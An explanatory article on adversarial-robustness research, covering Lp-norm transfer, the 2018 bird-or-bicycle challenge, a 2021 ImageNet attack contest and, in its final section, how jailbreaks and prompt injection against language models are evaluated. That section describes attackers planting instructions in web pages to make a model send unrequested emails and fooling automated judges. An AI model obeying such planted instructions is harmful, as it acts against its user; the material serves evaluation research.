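In the same experiments, robustness from L∞ training clearly transferred to some other attacks. On CIFAR10, L∞ training raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 0.4% to 54.5%, not far below the 65.0% of a network trained on ReColorAdv itself. Accuracy under L2 attacks rose from 0% to 19.2%. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar gain on CIFAR10 under L1 attacks, from 0% to 16.4%.

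L∞ training gave a large gain against ReColorAdv, but an L∞-trained network failed against Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts. This is probably because ReColorAdv limits how far colours may change, which keeps its images much closer to the L∞ ball, while Hosseini and Poovendran allowed any change of hue. L∞ training appears to help most when the new change is also small at every pixel.

Robustness can transfer better from other norms. The CIFAR10 network trained only on L1 changes scored 53.4% under L∞ attacks, compared with 71.0% for the one trained on L∞. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) explains that Croce and Hein proved that certified robustness to both L1 and L∞ changes yields a certificate for every other Lp norm. No comparable result links the norms to rotations or patches.

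### Benchmarks since 2023

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences by their performance against many attacks. It tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including Lp changes, spatial transformations and colour changes, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst-case attack. The range of strengths affects this result, because the worst case is taken over all 180 combinations of attack type and strength, including the most severe. *Auto-ART* (2026), on a tool for automated robustness testing, still cites *MultiRobustBench* as evidence about robustness to multiple attacks.

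Most recent work covers a narrower range of changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trained 240 combinations of pretrained network, loss and training procedure on each of six datasets, using L∞ changes of 4/255. It tested them on clean images, on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often performed best. The choice of network therefore affects how well L∞ training carries over, but all the deliberate attacks were norm-bounded.

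The gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack remains large even across three norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) trains several expert networks and combines them differently for each input. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reports 73.58% accuracy on clean images and 39.65% under the union of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, a difference of about 34 points. Two earlier methods scored 37.52% and 35.84% under the same attacks. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under the union of attacks was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for the earlier methods.

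Union scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the budgets. *S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR10 for two sets of budgets. The L1 budget is 12 in both, but the L∞ budget is 2/255 in one and 8/255 in the other, and the L2 budget is 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other.

Some researchers no longer expect a single round of training to cover future attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* treats defence as a continuing process in which the model adapts to new attacks. This suits a defender who can observe attacks and update the model, but it does not protect against attacks that nobody has noticed yet.

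## The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge and the problem of judging attacks

A test that uses a fixed list of attacks cannot measure resistance to attacks outside that list. In September 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, a contest with no such list. Attackers could submit any image that people would clearly recognise as a bird or a bicycle, whether or not it resembled an existing picture. The organisers were Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Ian Goodfellow of Google, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI.

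The challenge's organizers wanted classifiers that never make a confident mistake, meaning that they never give a wrong class when they could have abstained. The organizers were concerned with accidents as well as attacks. For example, a home assistant that is confidently wrong about whom its owner wants to text may send a private message to the wrong person, whereas an unsure assistant can ask.

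### The bird-or-bicycle task

Each defence had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Let o(x) be the class that all the human judges give to an image x. The goal was a classifier f with

$$f(x)\in\{o(x),\ \text{abstain}\}\quad\text{for every } x \text{ on which the judges agree}$$

A single image that violates this condition breaks the defence. Robust accuracy is much more forgiving, because it is an average.

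Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell whether an image clearly shows one or the other, and because ordinary machine learning makes no mistakes on normal test pictures of them. They also wanted a task that nobody could solve with a hand-written program. They expected that if the task were something like reversing a string, and entries had to use machine learning, the best entries would tend to be ones that barely qualified as machine learning.

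The pictures came from OpenImages, a public collection of photographs. The organisers hired people, called taskers, to label the pictures and planned to ask at least three taskers about each image an attacker submitted. Taskers had to say whether the image contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, answering "definitely yes", "definitely no", or one of two less certain options. A definite answer also meant the tasker was confident nobody else would guess the opposite.

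An image was valid only if every tasker found one class definitely present and the other definitely absent. The largest bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the image and be completely inside the frame, with nothing in front of it. Paintings, toys and sculptures did not count, but photorealistic renderings did.

These conditions exclude some visible attacks. A rotation that pushes a wing tip out of the frame makes the picture invalid. On a strict reading, a sticker on the bird's body does too, but a sticker beside the bird is acceptable. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, still told attackers that they could submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle". They mentioned new photographs, composites, three-dimensional renderings and the output of generative models. They discarded doubtful images, such as a bird riding a bicycle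 or an aerial view of a park, to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders, so a defence's failure could not be blamed on unclear pictures.

### From upload to verdict

The rules require every defence to be open source, so attackers have its code and trained parameters. An attacker who wants a defence to label a heron "bicycle" can therefore test thousands of computer renderings of herons before submitting any. The organisers insisted on this white-box access because they wanted models that make no confident mistakes, and without it a model could do well just because its mistakes were hard to find.

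The attacker uploads a rendering that works. Teams with a published preprint may submit up to ten images a day, and others can apply to the review board. The limit exists because people have to look at every image. Late each Friday evening, the organisers collect the week's images, publish them and send them to the taskers. If any tasker is uncertain, the image fails. The attacker can appeal in exceptional cases, but uploading a similar image is usually easier.

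If all the taskers see a bird and no bicycle in the heron picture, the organisers notify the defenders, who can appeal if they think the picture is ambiguous. The review board, made up of researchers who helped organise the contest, can then ask more taskers or decide for itself. If it overrules the taskers, it must publicly explain why. If the verdict stands, the attacker has broken the defence and wins a small cash prize. Teams that break the same defence in the same week share the prize. Every defence submitted later must also label the picture correctly or abstain on it.

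Attackers could win money only by breaking a staked defence, meaning one for which somebody had put up a prize. The review board planned to stake the most promising defences every few weeks, and any team could pay to stake its own. The first staked defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize pool, once the review board had re-examined every submitted image and confirmed that those the taskers rejected were invalid. The other half was for attackers. The proposal did not specify the pool's size.

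Earlier contests, such as one at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, had a fixed end date. Brown and colleagues wanted many rounds of attack and response, because real attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Defences only had to process one image per minute on a single graphics processor, so they could use methods that needed too much computation for ordinary use.

### Three versions of the 80% rule

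A model that abstains on every image makes no confident mistakes. To exclude such models, the organisers planned to test each defence on a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures, called the eligibility set. Their paper states the passing requirement in three different ways. The main text requires 80% accuracy. One appendix lets the model abstain on at most 20% of the set, and another requires "perfect accuracy on 80%" of it.

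The last wording is unclear. In the table below, it means that a model must answer at least 80% of the images and make no mistakes on those it answers. The table shows how hypothetical models tested on 1,000 images would do under each of the three wordings.

| Right | Wrong | Abstentions | 80% accuracy | At most 20% abstentions | Perfect on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 200 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
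| 850 | 50 | 100 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 700 | 200 | 100 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The choice among the three wordings would have affected which defences the organisers accepted, but probably not which one won. The test-set attack would soon break a model that mislabels 5% of ordinary birds and bicycles. Under any of the wordings, only a defence that makes almost no mistakes on ordinary pictures could survive for 90 days.

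### How many images the norm balls cover

In another appendix, Brown and colleagues estimate how small a share of all possible images the usual L∞ rules cover. They consider images of 229×229 pixels in which each pixel can take 256 values. With ε = 16, they allow each pixel 32 values. They then multiply the number of images in one ball by 40,152, the number of ImageNet test images, and assume that the balls hardly overlap. The share of all images that lie inside at least one ball is then at most

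$$\frac{40{,}152\times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}}=40{,}152\times\Big(\frac{1}{8}\Big)^{52{,}441}\approx 10^{-47{,}354}$$

The paper gives the result as 10⁻⁴⁴⁹⁴, but it should be about 10⁻⁴⁷³⁵⁴. The base-10 logarithm of 8 is about 0.90309, and multiplying it by 52,441 gives 47,358.9. The 40,152 test images reduce that exponent by only 4.6.

The formula contains two smaller errors. A change of up to 16 in either direction leaves 33 possible values instead of 32, because the pixel may also stay the same. Correcting this raises the share to about 10⁻⁴⁶⁶⁵⁴. The formula also counts one value per pixel, but a colour image has three. Correcting only this second error lowers the share to about 10⁻¹⁴²⁰⁷².

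All these versions support the claim that norm balls contain almost none of the possible images, but nearly any limit on the attacker would also exclude almost all of them, mainly because an image has so many pixels. Even if each pixel could take 255 of its 256 values, the same formula would give a share of only about 10⁻⁸⁵.

Nearly all the images in the count are random noise, which the taskers would reject, so the calculation does not show how many clear pictures of birds and bicycles lie outside the balls. Experiments with rotations and colour shifts provide better evidence on that point, because people can recognise the objects in the altered pictures.

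### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up to see whether anyone could defeat three fixed attacks on the same task. The first, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the model's output scores and searches for errors inside an L∞ ball. The second, the Boundary attack, uses only the model's decisions and follows the boundary between the classes to find a small L2 change. The third was Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over rotations and shifts.

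Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an index entry that reproduces the project's web page, preserves the leaderboard. The leaderboard lists 1,000 examples each for SPSA and the grid search and 100 for the Boundary attack. The scores are for 80% coverage, meaning that the model answers 80% of the images and abstains on the rest.

| Defence | Date | Clean images | Common corruptions | Spatial grid | SPSA | Boundary |
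|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet, trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the warm-up, rotations and shifts hardly affected the undefended network trained on ImageNet, although small pixel changes fooled it nearly every time. The same kind of grid search over rotations and shifts had done far more damage to Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network, but the warm-up task was easier because it had only two very different classes and let the model abstain.

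A separate warm-up used two classes of MNIST digits. Its adversarially trained baseline scored 19.6% under SPSA and 0% under the other two attacks, and the undefended baseline scored 0% under all three.

Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li submitted TRADESv2, which builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES had also won the robust-model track of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Chongli Qin submitted the December 2019 entry with Jonathan Uesato, who had also worked on the SPSA attack. TRADESv2 would have failed by the standard of the full contest, because any score below 100% means that the model gave at least one wrong answer without abstaining.

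A perfect score is weak evidence of robustness, however, because the attacks were fixed. Brown and colleagues expected many "uninteresting defenses" and built one as an illustration. It adds a little random noise to each image and rounds the model's output scores to 0 or 1. The noise moves the decision boundary slightly with every query, so the Boundary attack fails to track it. The rounding removes the small differences in score from which SPSA estimates a gradient. Both attacks fail, although the model is no better at recognising birds. The defense does not stop the grid search, which works by brute force.

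The two leading entries scored 99.5% and 100% under the grid search, so they had probably learned more than this trick. But the leaderboard does not show how they would perform against an attacker who had studied their design, or against pictures made without any of the three methods.

### Whether the contest ever opened

According to the project's Ecosyste.ms page, in April 2020 the organisers were checking the December 2019 entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. There appears to be no public record that the contest then opened, that anyone staked a defence, or that the organisers paid a prize.

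The project's code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a Good First Issue listing updated in December 2025. By then the code had moved from Google's account to one belonging to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The lack of a record doesn't prove that no contest took place, but the organisers planned to publish new attacks every week, so even a short contest would probably have left traces. No defence therefore seems to have faced 90 days of arbitrary images under these rules.

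### Abstention, two classes and the cost of judges

The rules let a defender train a model that answers only when an image closely resembles ordinary ones and abstains on everything else. Whether this is a loophole depends on what the model is for. Abstaining is a real solution if a person can take over doubtful cases, but a self-driving car that abstained on every pedestrian in an unusual costume would be of little use. Such a model would also be hard to build, because it would need a reliable way to recognise unusual images, and Carlini and Wagner had already broken many detectors of adversarial images.

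The eligibility set contained only ordinary pictures, so it could not be used to distinguish a generally competent model from one that abstains on anything unfamiliar. A second set of unusual but harmless pictures, with its own limit on abstentions, would have measured how often a defence abstains unnecessarily.

A team could also submit many defences to learn which pictures were in the private set, then answer only on those. The organisers reserved the right to run further tests against such overfitting. They cited a 2015 news report about another AI contest that had barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu.

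The challenge used only two classes, birds and bicycles, which makes a defence's failure more informative than its success. People hardly ever confuse the two, whereas even people struggle to tell some ImageNet classes apart. If every defence had failed on such an easy task, the same methods would have seemed hopeless on harder ones. A defence that survived would have shown only that the attackers who took part, for the prizes on offer, had not found a mistake in 90 days. Brown and colleagues accepted that their goal may be achievable only on a limited set of unambiguous tasks.

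Human judging also takes money and time. If 50 teams each submitted ten images a day and three taskers judged each image, they would have to make 1,500 judgements daily. The framework *SCOOTER* recommends a base rate of £9 an hour for studies of about 18 minutes, in which each participant rates 100 images. That comes to 2.7 pence per rating, or about £40 for 1,500, before platform fees and payments to people who fail the initial checks. The contest's questions would take longer to answer because taskers also had to outline the object, but the bill would still have been small for a company the size of Google. Human judges are too slow for adversarial training, however, so defenders would still have had to train on changes that a computer can label.

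Requiring unanimity also means rejecting some valid attacks. If each tasker independently hesitates over 5% of clear images, a panel of three will reject about 14% of them and a panel of five about 23%. This does little harm in a contest where attackers can try again, but it would bias a study that measured how often an attack succeeds.

### The 2021 contest on ImageNet

A later contest was also called unrestricted but required attackers to modify given photographs. Researchers at Alibaba, Tsinghua University and elsewhere organised it, and Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. All the contestants were attackers. They received ImageNet photographs that the target networks classified correctly and, without access to those networks, had to alter the photographs so that the networks misclassified them.

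In each of the first two stages, a computer scored the altered versions of 5,000 photographs with the formula

$$100\times S_{ASR}\times S_{FID}\times S_{LPIPS}$$

S_ASR is the share of images that fooled the networks. S_FID falls as the altered set of images becomes less like the original set, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the two sets' overall statistics. S_LPIPS falls from 1 to 0 as the LPIPS distance between a photograph and its altered version rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

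The organisers included an LPIPS term in the score to stop contestants from submitting adversarial images they had found online instead of altering the photographs provided, but the term also penalises large edits. An attack that fooled the networks every time at an LPIPS distance of 0.6 would lose 55% of its score through this term alone.

People judged the final stage, which used 5,000 new photographs. Five annotators compared each successful image with its original. A majority decided whether it still showed the same thing, and all five rated its quality on a five-point scale. The final score was

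$$\sum_{\hat x:\,F(\hat x)\neq y} S_s(\hat x)\,\frac{S_q(\hat x)}{5}$$

where S_s is 1 if the meaning is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average quality rating. As published, the scale makes 1 the best quality, yet the formula gives more points for higher numbers, so one of them is probably the wrong way round.

| Place and team | Main method | Success rate in stage two | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
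| 1. AdvRandom | Smallest L∞ change expected to work, from 4 to 64 on the 0–255 scale | 82.8% | 2,210 |
| 2. GoodAdv | Changes concentrated in fine detail | 76.0% | 2,114 |
| 3. DemiguiseWoo | Pixel changes with a penalty for LPIPS distance and squared error | 76.6% | 1,861 |
| 4. Advers | L∞ changes of up to 32 | 80.0% | 1,816 |
| 5. fangzheng00 | L∞ changes of up to 16 | 80.0% | 1,805 |

Three of the top five teams used the kind of bounded change the contest was meant to move beyond. Advers tried many methods and chose L∞ changes because they earned a higher machine score. The winning team, which included Hongyang Zhang of TRADESv2, attacked one group of networks and checked the result on another. It enlarged the change until the second group gave the true class a very low probability. Stopping there suited the contest, which rewarded attackers for staying close to the original.

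Image quality mattered more than success rate in the final ranking. The winners calculated an average quality score of 2.85 out of 5 for their images. By the same formula, Advers's images scored about 1.9, although they fooled the networks on 95.5% of the final photographs.

The winners report in their later paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), that they came first among 1,559 teams. Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from about 100 teams, so the 1,559 figure probably includes teams that registered but never submitted.

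*SCOOTER* cites the 2018 proposal and the 2021 contest as informal sources for its definition, which requires an altered image to look unmodified. That requirement fits the 2021 contest reasonably well, because annotators rated quality against the original image, but it does not fit the 2018 rules.

### Judging attacks on language models

Large language models write text instead of choosing a class, so an attack on one can have many outcomes. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to make a model produce content that its safeguards are meant to block. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that problems in research on such attacks are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those with images. Carlini, one of the paper's four authors, had helped design the 2018 contest. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

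Jailbreak research has no equivalent of the norm ball because a harmful reply from a language model is unacceptable whatever the input was. The attacker has no original to preserve and may write anything. The correct label for an image, however, depends on what the image shows. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so researchers needed a rule to keep the altered image similar to the original. Some jailbreak studies also let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless to study with an image classifier, because an attacker could simply train it to give wrong answers.

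In the bird-or-bicycle contest, people judged the input, and a computer could check whether the model's answer matched their label. With jailbreaks, someone has to judge whether the output is harmful instead, and harm has no formal definition. Early studies searched the replies for particular phrases, while later ones usually had another language model judge them.

Rando and colleagues describe several weaknesses in these automated judges. Many implementations count any reply other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is harmless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. If a defence filters replies much as the judge does, it can get a nearly perfect score and still let through every harmful reply that the judge misses.

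Human judges do not fully solve this problem. Almost anyone can recognise a bird, but a person without technical training may not know whether dangerous instructions would work. Even a correct judgement of the output may reveal little about the model. If a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the reply contains that text but exposes no important new weakness. Researchers have no agreed standard for which inputs count as real attacks.

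Like a classifier that abstains on every image, a language model that refuses every request is safe under the test but useless. The 2018 organisers could set a minimum score on one set of pictures because their classifiers had only one task. People use language models for an open-ended range of tasks, and whether an answer is useful depends on the person and the situation. An evaluator therefore has to choose which kinds of usefulness to measure, and a defence may damage kinds the evaluator does not measure.

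The 2018 contest also depended on published models that did not change. Many leading language models are available only as online services, and their developers may update them without notice. If an attack stops working, outside researchers may not know whether the model has become more robust or the developer has just blocked that attack. Rando and colleagues add that human experts still find stronger attacks on language models than automatic searches do, whereas automatic searches did better on images. An evaluation that uses only automated attacks may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, as the fixed attacks in the warm-up could.

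Rando and colleagues also discuss the more favourable view that researchers have moved from toy problems to real attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. Another favourable view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors because some outputs are never acceptable, whereas the label "guacamole" is wrong for a picture of a cat but right for a picture of guacamole. They reply that it is difficult to specify what a model must never produce, because the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

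They recommend that papers state whether they study a real security problem or try to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration that a deployed model can cause clear and immediate harm is valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific work, they prefer narrow problems with formal rules, like those the norm ball provided for images. For example, a study of language models could limit the attacker to adding a short passage of fixed length before a request. This would allow fair comparisons between defences, but a real attacker could ignore the limit.

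An evaluator can directly check the results of some attacks on language models. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. If that action is sending an email, the evaluator only has to check whether the model sent it. Test environments that record such actions can precisely measure both the attack's success and the model's usefulness. According to Rando and colleagues, however, adding new tasks to these environments is expensive, and the environments are still simulations.
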